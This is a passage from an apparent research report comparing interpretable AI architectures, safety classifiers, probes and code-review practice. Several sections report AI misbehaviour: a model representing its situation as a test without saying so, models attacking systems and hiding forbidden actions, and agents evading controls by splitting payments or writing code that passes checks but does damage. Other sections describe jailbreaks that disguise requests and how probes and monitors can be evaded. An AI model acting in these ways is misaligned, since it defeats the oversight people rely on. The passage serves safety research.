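In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons in ordinary dense models for safety work, which required no new architecture. Neurons were better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Evidence from neurons also suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge had hidden the knowledge instead of removing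 it.

### If the neurons are readable

If Goodfire is right, there is less reason to build readable architectures. Using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for a weight-sparse transformer is hard to justify if the only benefit is neurons that people can name.

Clear neurons don't make a whole model readable, because they read from and write to a shared residual stream that may contain superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both would create too much interference.

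The connections between neurons are also still dense. Even with a good label for what every neuron detects and adds, a reader would have to follow thousands of small influences to work out why a particular neuron was active. Goodfire's descriptions supply the labels that Wentworth thought were missing from learned logic, while weight-sparse transformers and gate networks supply short, exact connections between units. Neither approach has yet supplied both in a capable language model.

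### Translating activations into text

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on these tools in production. They aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. Its two parts start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which has to express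 everything through a fixed list of features, a natural language autoencoder can use any sentence.

Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the two copies could in principle learn wording that helps rebuild the vector but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they checked important findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

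Someone reading only its outputs would have missed this, and the need for such tools is growing. According to Lindsey, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

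The description comes from a second dense network that nobody can read, so Rudin's objection to explanations applies here in a strong form. A reader has no exact list of steps to check the description against. But an incomplete description can still be useful. A monitor that detects some of the suspicions a model represents internally but does not output may prevent harm, even if it can't explain how the model multiplies. Smith and co-authors at Google DeepMind similarly want interpretability researchers to work directly on safety problems and judge their progress by experiments on those problems.

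### Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a full account of how a large neural network works might never be possible. They see such a network as a complex system whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A model may take up a terabyte, and there may be no explanation of it that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend starting with large-scale patterns in a model's activity instead of individual neurons and circuits, much as a weather forecaster works with air pressure instead of single molecules.

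Slow progress on complete explanations is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Goodfire's results suggest that researchers may have been studying the wrong units, in which case past failures are weaker evidence about what is possible. An explanation also doesn't have to be small enough for one person to remember. People can use an encyclopedia without memorising it if each article makes sense and they can find the right one.

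If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, however, their argument also applies to models that are interpretable by construction. A language model has to store an enormous number of facts and language patterns, whether in dense weights or in logic gates. The architecture can make each piece clearer and easier to find, but a full description of the model will still be long.

### Converting attention into rules

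Any explanation of a dense model may disagree with the model. Conversion avoids this by running the explanation in place of the original. In November 2026, Li and colleagues converted two small transformers, DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters) and BERT-base (109 million). The DistilGPT2 circuit classified the tweet "So exhausted I could cry" in the discussion of labels.

In the circuit, each token has a discrete state instead of a vector. An attention head uses small tables to look up an integer score for each pair of tokens, then selects every token whose score is within a set margin of the highest. If the scores are 9, 8 and 3 and the margin is 1, it selects the first two. Logical rules then compute each token's next state from the states of the selected tokens. The vote on the emotion comes after the last block.

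The program shortens its rules by allowing either output for combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose A never occurs without B, and the next state should be 1 when both are 1 and 0 whenever A is 0. The rule can then be "A" instead of "A AND B". This is harmless on familiar tweets, but a new tweet with A and without B would get a 1 that neither the data nor the original network supports.

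Li and colleagues replaced the blocks one at a time, starting with the last. After each replacement, they retrained the remaining dense blocks to work with the circuit above them. They also proved that the blocks' errors add up rather than multiply. If each of six blocks gives the wrong states for 2% of tweets when its inputs are correct, and the final vote is wrong for 3%, the whole circuit is wrong for at most 6 × 2% + 3% = 15% of tweets.

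They used only training tweets that the original network had classified correctly, to avoid wasting the circuit's rules on copying the network's mistakes. The table compares two versions of the circuit with the original networks and a "bag of words", a simple model that adds up a weight for each word fragment. "Agreement" is the share of test tweets on which a model gives the same answer as the original network.

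| Model | DistilGPT2 accuracy | Agreement | BERT-base accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Circuit, attention by scores | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit, attention by rules | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

The better circuit lost about eight percentage points of accuracy. For DistilGPT2, it beat the bag of words by only 2.5 points, a small gain for converting six layers of attention. The version that also expresses attention as rules is closer to a readable program, but it did worse than the bag of words on both models.

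The circuit is also a poor explanation of the original network, since the two disagree on about 30% of test tweets. When only one to three of DistilGPT2's six blocks were replaced, the model agreed with the original on 82–91% of tweets and was slightly more accurate.

Li and colleagues report the circuit's size in literals (each appearance of a condition or its negation), not in rules. The better DistilGPT2 circuit has 240,439 literals. Of these, 12,006 are in the rules that move tokens between states, and most of the rest are in the tables that attention uses. Reading them all at one per second would take almost three days, and the reader would still have to work out what the states mean. BERT's circuit has about twice as many literals.

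The conversion has clearer benefits for hardware. Li and colleagues estimate that the DistilGPT2 circuit would classify a tweet in one to two microseconds on an FPGA, hundreds of times faster than the original on a GPU. Both models only sort tweets into four emotions, and nobody has yet used this method to convert a model that writes text.

### Splitting weights into sparse factors

The method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, from August 2026, makes a smaller change. It replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

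W ≈ AB

A row of new units sits between A and B. Each unit reads a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. Suppose a unit's reading weights are 0.5 for input 3 and −0.2 for input 7, and its writing weights are 2 for output 1 and 1 for output 4. If input 3 has the value 4 and input 7 has the value 5, the unit's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, so it adds 2 to output 1 and 1 to output 4. Researchers can switch off such a unit and see what changes, as they do with neurons in a weight-sparse transformer.

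The program fits A and B to keep the layer's outputs close to the originals on sample text, with a fixed limit on nonzero entries. For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, this took a few thousand tokens, compared with about a million for transcoders and another method. The resulting circuits also had fewer connections on all four test tasks. Two other ways of splitting the same matrix, both exact but dense, needed more connections, so the advantage comes from the zeros and not just from adding new units.

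The researchers got similar results on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, but left the rest of the model dense. The largest model in which they replaced every attention and MLP matrix was GPT-2 Small. Errors built up across its 48 matrices, resulting in a loss of 3.90, which further training of the nonzero entries reduced to 3.44. A weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after training from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens. The conversion used less than 1% as many tokens (20.6 million).

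This looks like a way to get a weight-sparse transformer with much less computation, but the match was at 68% sparsity, while the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues have 99.9% of their weights at zero. The sparse factors can still leave each unit with many connections. The matrix that the researchers studied most closely has 2.36 million weights. If its factors have half that many nonzero entries, shared among 767 units (roughly the average per matrix in one of their tests), each unit has about 1,500 connections.

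Some of the units have recognisable meanings. The researchers examined six of the most important units in a circuit for choosing a number greater than another. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or names. As with neurons, the researchers labelled each unit by looking at the texts that activated it most.

### Comparing the approaches

The sizes in this table are in different units and don't measure capability, since a gate does far less than a parameter. The faithfulness tests also measure different things, because a gate network is its own complete description, while a post-hoc explanation has to be checked against the model it describes.

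| Approach | Largest model reached | Extra cost | Left unexplained | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate networks | 61 million gates, for small photographs | Slow training, and lower accuracy on harder images | What groups of gates represent | Testing every input, or proofs by a solver |
| Learned programs | Transformer Program with a 10,000-word vocabulary | Accuracy falls quickly as tasks get harder | Groups of words without clear meanings, and sums of many decimal weights | Running the extracted program, on every short input where possible |
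| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Most of the model outside the task circuits | Removing nodes, and predicting failures of the full model |
| Concept-layer models | 8 billion parameters | Labelling the training data, and some loss of performance | Dense layers before the concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual | Removing the residual, and editing concepts |
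| Conversion after training | BERT-base and GPT-2 Small, for whole models | About 8 points of accuracy for rules, or some further training for sparse factors | Meanings of states and units | Agreement with the original, and removing units |
| Post-hoc explanation | Claude Opus 4.6, and open models with trillions of parameters | Training or running other models to produce explanations | Error terms, weak activations and most interactions between parts | Simulating neurons, rebuilding activations, and checks by other methods |

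## Which frontier workloads readable models could carry

None of the architectures in this report could replace a frontier model today, but some could take over part of its work. Whether that part would matter for alignment depends on how we measure it. We could measure the share of computation that runs in readable models, or the share of consequential decisions they handle, such as approving a payment or deleting a file. We could also count the safety functions they perform, such as screening requests for help with weapons.

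These shares can differ widely. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model needs about 54 billion, at two per parameter, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation, but it performs a complete safety function if it screens every conversation.

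The decisions a readable model makes are harder to count. Suppose an AI agent uses a dense model to read the documents in an insurance claim and record ten yes-or-no facts, then applies a readable list of rules to approve or reject the claim. The rules make every decision but do almost none of the computation. If the dense model wrongly records that the damage was accidental, the rules will approve a claim they should have rejected. The rules make that decision only in a formal sense, because the dense model supplied the fact that determined it.

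### Replacing the whole model

A readable model that replaced the frontier model outright would take over all three shares. Weight-sparse transformers are the most natural candidates because they are ordinary language models with most connections missing. However, they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

We can convert this penalty into years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a developer gives a sparse model the same training budget as the best dense model of the day. It should then perform like a dense model with 100 to 1,000 times less training compute, which puts it behind by

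years = log(penalty) / log(yearly growth)

At fivefold growth, a penalty of 100 gives 2.9 years and a penalty of 1,000 gives 4.3. Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth changes these figures only a little.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Delay if the penalty is 100 | Delay if the penalty is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 times | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
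| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The estimated delay of three or four years assumes that the penalty stays the same at scale. Gao and colleagues measured it only on small models, so it could be larger for a frontier model. It could also shrink, since they see considerable room for better training methods. For example, many neurons in their models stop doing anything during training, which wastes compute. Better algorithms for dense models would shorten the delay if they also worked on sparse models, and lengthen it if they didn't.

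The penalty also applies every time the model runs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Doing the same work with equally capable sparse models would cost about $1 trillion a quarter, even at the lower penalty. If a company offered a weaker sparse model instead, its customers could buy a much better dense model elsewhere for the same price.

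### A light touch or a crippled model

A more general objection applies to every method that trains for readability. Deep learning works well partly because training can arrange a model's internal variables in whatever way lowers the loss, and people may not find that arrangement simple. A designer can add constraints that favour simplicity, such as a limit on the number of connections. But according to this objection, weak constraints leave the model almost as messy as before, strong ones remove the freedom that made training effective, and no setting in between gives a model that is both readable and competitive.

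The architectures in this report partly fit that description. Steerling-8B's concept layer adds fairly little overhead, but the layers before it remain dense. Transformer Programs are much stricter and quickly lose accuracy on harder tasks.

One reply is that a constraint does harm only if it excludes structure that the task has. Convolution, for example, made Petersen and colleagues' gate networks more accurate and also gave a reader fewer different parts to understand. Someone who discovered similar regularities in language could build them into a model and make it both more readable and more capable.

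Nobody has yet found constraints of this kind that make a general language model readable. Searching for them is also risky, because a partial discovery might make models more capable well before it made them understandable enough to be safe. Another option is to accept that a readable model will be weaker and use it only where a weak model is good enough.

### The argument for partial use

Using readable models for part of the work avoids most of the cost. The argument that this would make a system safer needs four premises:

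1. The task separates from the rest of the system's work.
2. A readable model can do the task accurately enough.
3. The model is still readable at the size the task requires.
4. The risk lies in that task, and not in the parts that stay dense.

If one of these is false, the replacement may still save money, but its readability will do little for safety. Safety classifiers are a good test because developers already run them as separate components, and many are small.

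### What safety classifiers run on now

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

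The earlier version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The new one adds about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers spent 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability but no "universal jailbreak", meaning a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on many different questions.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear probe failed badly on long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of an attack score 5 each and 990 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is −0.94, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The probe they selected instead computes a weighted average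 in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example is 5. Averaging also caused the bracket-counting circuit in Gao's sparse model to fail on long lists.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
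| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Linear probe with averaging | 1.05% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less than the language models. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

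Developers already use very small models for an important safety function, but these models aren't readable. A linear probe takes thousands of unnamed activations as input, and the selected probe also passes them through an MLP. Probes can be this small because the dense model has already done most of the text processing. Classifiers that start from the text are much larger. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that open classifiers with seven to nine billion parameters take 50 to 90 milliseconds per check, compared with 4 milliseconds for a probe that reuses the main model's activations.

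Screening can also require reading the request and the answer together. Anthropic's first classifiers judged inputs and outputs separately, and attackers exploited this by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless without the request. A classifier that read both cut successful attacks by more than half but increased compute by 50%, so the company put a stage that uses less compute in front of it.

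### Logic rules as safety filters

The oldest readable filters search for keywords or fixed patterns. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, concludes that learned classifiers capture more complex patterns and generalise better to new attacks. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) scored prompts for readable signs of an attack, such as text that imitates the system prompt or tries to override earlier instructions. Transformers were the best detectors overall, but adding these scores gave modest improvements in some settings.

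Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, went further and built complete monitors from logic gates. They take features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma-2-9B and convert each into bits. One bit records whether the feature was active at the last token, another whether it was active at any token, and another whether it was active at least twice. This gives millions of bits, so the program keeps the few with the largest difference

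|P(bit is 1, given a positive example) − P(bit is 1, given a negative example)|

A feature active in 70% of spam messages and 10% of others scores 0.6. This ranking fails when the answer is the XOR of two independent bits that are each 1 half the time. Both bits score 0, so the program discards them, even though together they determine the answer.

The program then looks for a circuit of at most five gates. In one simplified example, the circuit flags a message as spam if a feature for special offers is active anywhere and a feature for personal names is not active at the end. It flags "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John". The average circuit used 3.8 features and 3.5 gates.

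| Classifier | Average accuracy on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | 83.8% |
| Probe on 16,384 autoencoder features | 81.7% |
| Logic circuit, all layers and tokens | 80.5% |
| Logic circuit, one layer and last token only | 74.0% |

The two probes used only one layer and the last token, so the last row is the fairer comparison, and there the circuits were clearly worse. The loss comes from using so few features, not from the gates. When Spanioli and David gave a circuit's features to other kinds of classifier, including a dense network, accuracy stayed between 80.4% and 80.6%.

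They also compared three ways of finding the circuits. A program that searches directly through logical formulas gave the most accurate circuit on 12 tasks, and converting a weighted sum into gates did so on 8. Gradient descent, the method behind most of the gate networks in this report, was best on 4. Direct search is practical at this size, so there is less need for a continuous relaxation.

The circuits did well when detecting a topic was enough to settle the answer, as with spam or clickbait. They beat the autoencoder probe by 2.6 percentage points on average on 13 such tasks, but were 5.6 points behind on 11 tasks that depend on how sentences or ideas relate. That weakness is discouraging for safety, since a request that calls a poison a flavouring is dangerous only because of how its parts relate. The tests didn't include live monitoring of agents, so they don't show how such circuits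 would handle real attacks.

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) tested logical rules on jailbreaks, using a language model with one billion parameters. The best rule blocks a prompt when at least eight of 134 selected features are active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 21.6% of the safe ones. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, then out of a million messages the rule would catch 788 harmful ones and block about 216,000 harmless ones. At the refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its own system, about 500 harmless messages would be blocked.

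A better autoencoder might improve this result, since Aswal and Hudelot trained theirs on only 1,500 prompts, all of them harmful. But the rule is less readable than it looks, because each of the 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm. A reader who knows that eight of them were active still can't tell what was wrong with the prompt. Spanioli and David similarly warn that the machine-written descriptions of their features are sometimes vague or wrong. They haven't tested whether people understand the circuits better than a short list of weights.

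Adding rules to gain accuracy would make a filter harder to read. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025) notes that large datasets typically produce hundreds or thousands of clauses, too many for a person to inspect. Rules seem better suited to filters whose inputs already have fixed meanings. For example, *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (2026) uses Tsetlin machines to detect malicious PDF files.

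*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) proves that every dense safety classifier it tested has gaps through which harmful content can pass. Small circuits have a clear advantage here because a developer can check their response to every combination of input bits. A circuit with six input bits has only 64 combinations. This check would reveal a mistake in the logic, but not a feature that fails to respond to a disguised attack.

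For now, logic circuits look more useful alongside existing classifiers than in place of them. They add little enough overhead for this, since Spanioli and David's system kept 97–98% of its normal speed while running 1,000 of them at once. A developer could use them to look for shortcuts in training data, such as a spam label that depends on a greeting, and leave the decision to block a message to a more accurate model.

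### Code in place of model calls

Some of the work that companies now give to language models is a fixed procedure repeated thousands of times. *Compiled AI* (2026) proposes having the model write the procedure once, as code. The code must pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy, and then it runs without the model deciding what to do next. If a step still needs a language model, the code calls one using input and output formats fixed in advance.

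*Agentic Compilation* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated tasks on websites. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a company runs it 500 times. An agent that calls the model at every step makes 10,000 calls, while having the model write a reusable workflow may take only one. The company would have to repair or rewrite the workflow whenever a change to the website broke it.

Having current models write programs could move more computation and more decisions into readable form than any architecture in this report, and it requires no new way of training. These programs usually have named variables and separate functions, which learned circuits lack. A program can be a poor substitute for a language model, though, where the steps aren't known in advance. Code can check whether an insurance claim arrived before the deadline, but judging whether a customer's letter describes an accident still takes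 a language model or a person.

### Does anyone read the code?

A program can be readable without anyone reading it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and AI tools had written about 90% of them.

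| Type of review | Share of pull requests before | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled because the company also had more people contributing. The share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, and much of their extra work was approving pull requests without comment.

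The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects. They would also miss a subtle change that an AI system made on purpose, unless someone noticed it.

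The same thing is happening where AI models are built. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line.

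Using AI as the reviewer may be sensible, but people then have to trust another dense model's account of the code instead of reading it themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also found no clear sign that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of code. Readable code still has an advantage over dense weights, because compilers, tests and solvers can check it without anyone trusting a model's description.

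Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Contributors would need a thorough understanding of the design and the code, but wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. Readable architectures could eventually make it reasonable to require that explanation too, but people would still need time to read the models, and they already have too little time to read ordinary code.

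### Where the risk lies

A filter or workflow may control the wrong part of the system even if someone has read it carefully, because the dense model would still produce the plans and judgements behind its behaviour in untested situations. In the insurance example, clearer final rules wouldn't help if the agent had recorded a false fact.

A readable component has more effect when its inputs don't come from the dense model's judgement. Suppose an agent can request a money transfer, but ordinary software checks the amount and recipient against a list of limits before sending anything. The software records both facts directly, so the agent can't get a larger payment through by describing it differently. This check takes almost no computation, yet it controls a consequential decision however the model arrived at the request. Companies can already write such rules without learning them from data.

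The protection covers only harms that someone has anticipated and can describe in terms of such facts. An agent could split a large payment into many small ones, or write code that passes every check but still does damage. Bodkin and colleagues list evading system controls among the misbehaviours researchers have already seen in AI agents. Closing these gaps requires either predicting them one by one or learning more about what happens inside the dense model.

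### Small readable models as objects of study

A readable model could help with that second task without carrying any of the frontier model's workload. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At the current penalty, a sparse model of similar ability would need roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it had identified by mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A large company could therefore afford to train such a sparse model, though it might cost about as much as a frontier model. Better training methods since 2020 should reduce the compute needed, while any growth in the penalty at scale would increase it.

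This use largely avoids the "crippled model" objection, since a research model doesn't have to be commercially competitive. The hope is that small sparse models and large dense ones share mechanisms. One encouraging example is the two-step lookup, which appears in Transformer Programs, ordinary transformers and a sparse model. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models mostly predict the same tokens poorly, but this is weak evidence, because two models can do badly on the same word and still work in quite different ways.

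Some hope that a readable GPT-3 would show how to build a model with a separate, adjustable component for its goals, but trained models may have no such component. Knowing how a model generalises might also do little to make training cheaper, and then developers would have no commercial reason to adopt the new design.

For safety, the larger problem is that the behaviours people most want to understand may appear only in stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output didn't mention one, and a model at the level of GPT-3 probably couldn't do anything comparable. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest using their bridges to connect a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take less compute than explaining everything the frontier model does, and the result could support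 a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Gao and colleagues have so far tested the bridges on simple coding tasks. Deception would be much harder to study this way, because researchers would first have to collect examples of it, and a model might deceive people in ways the examples don't cover. Gao and colleagues also accept, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
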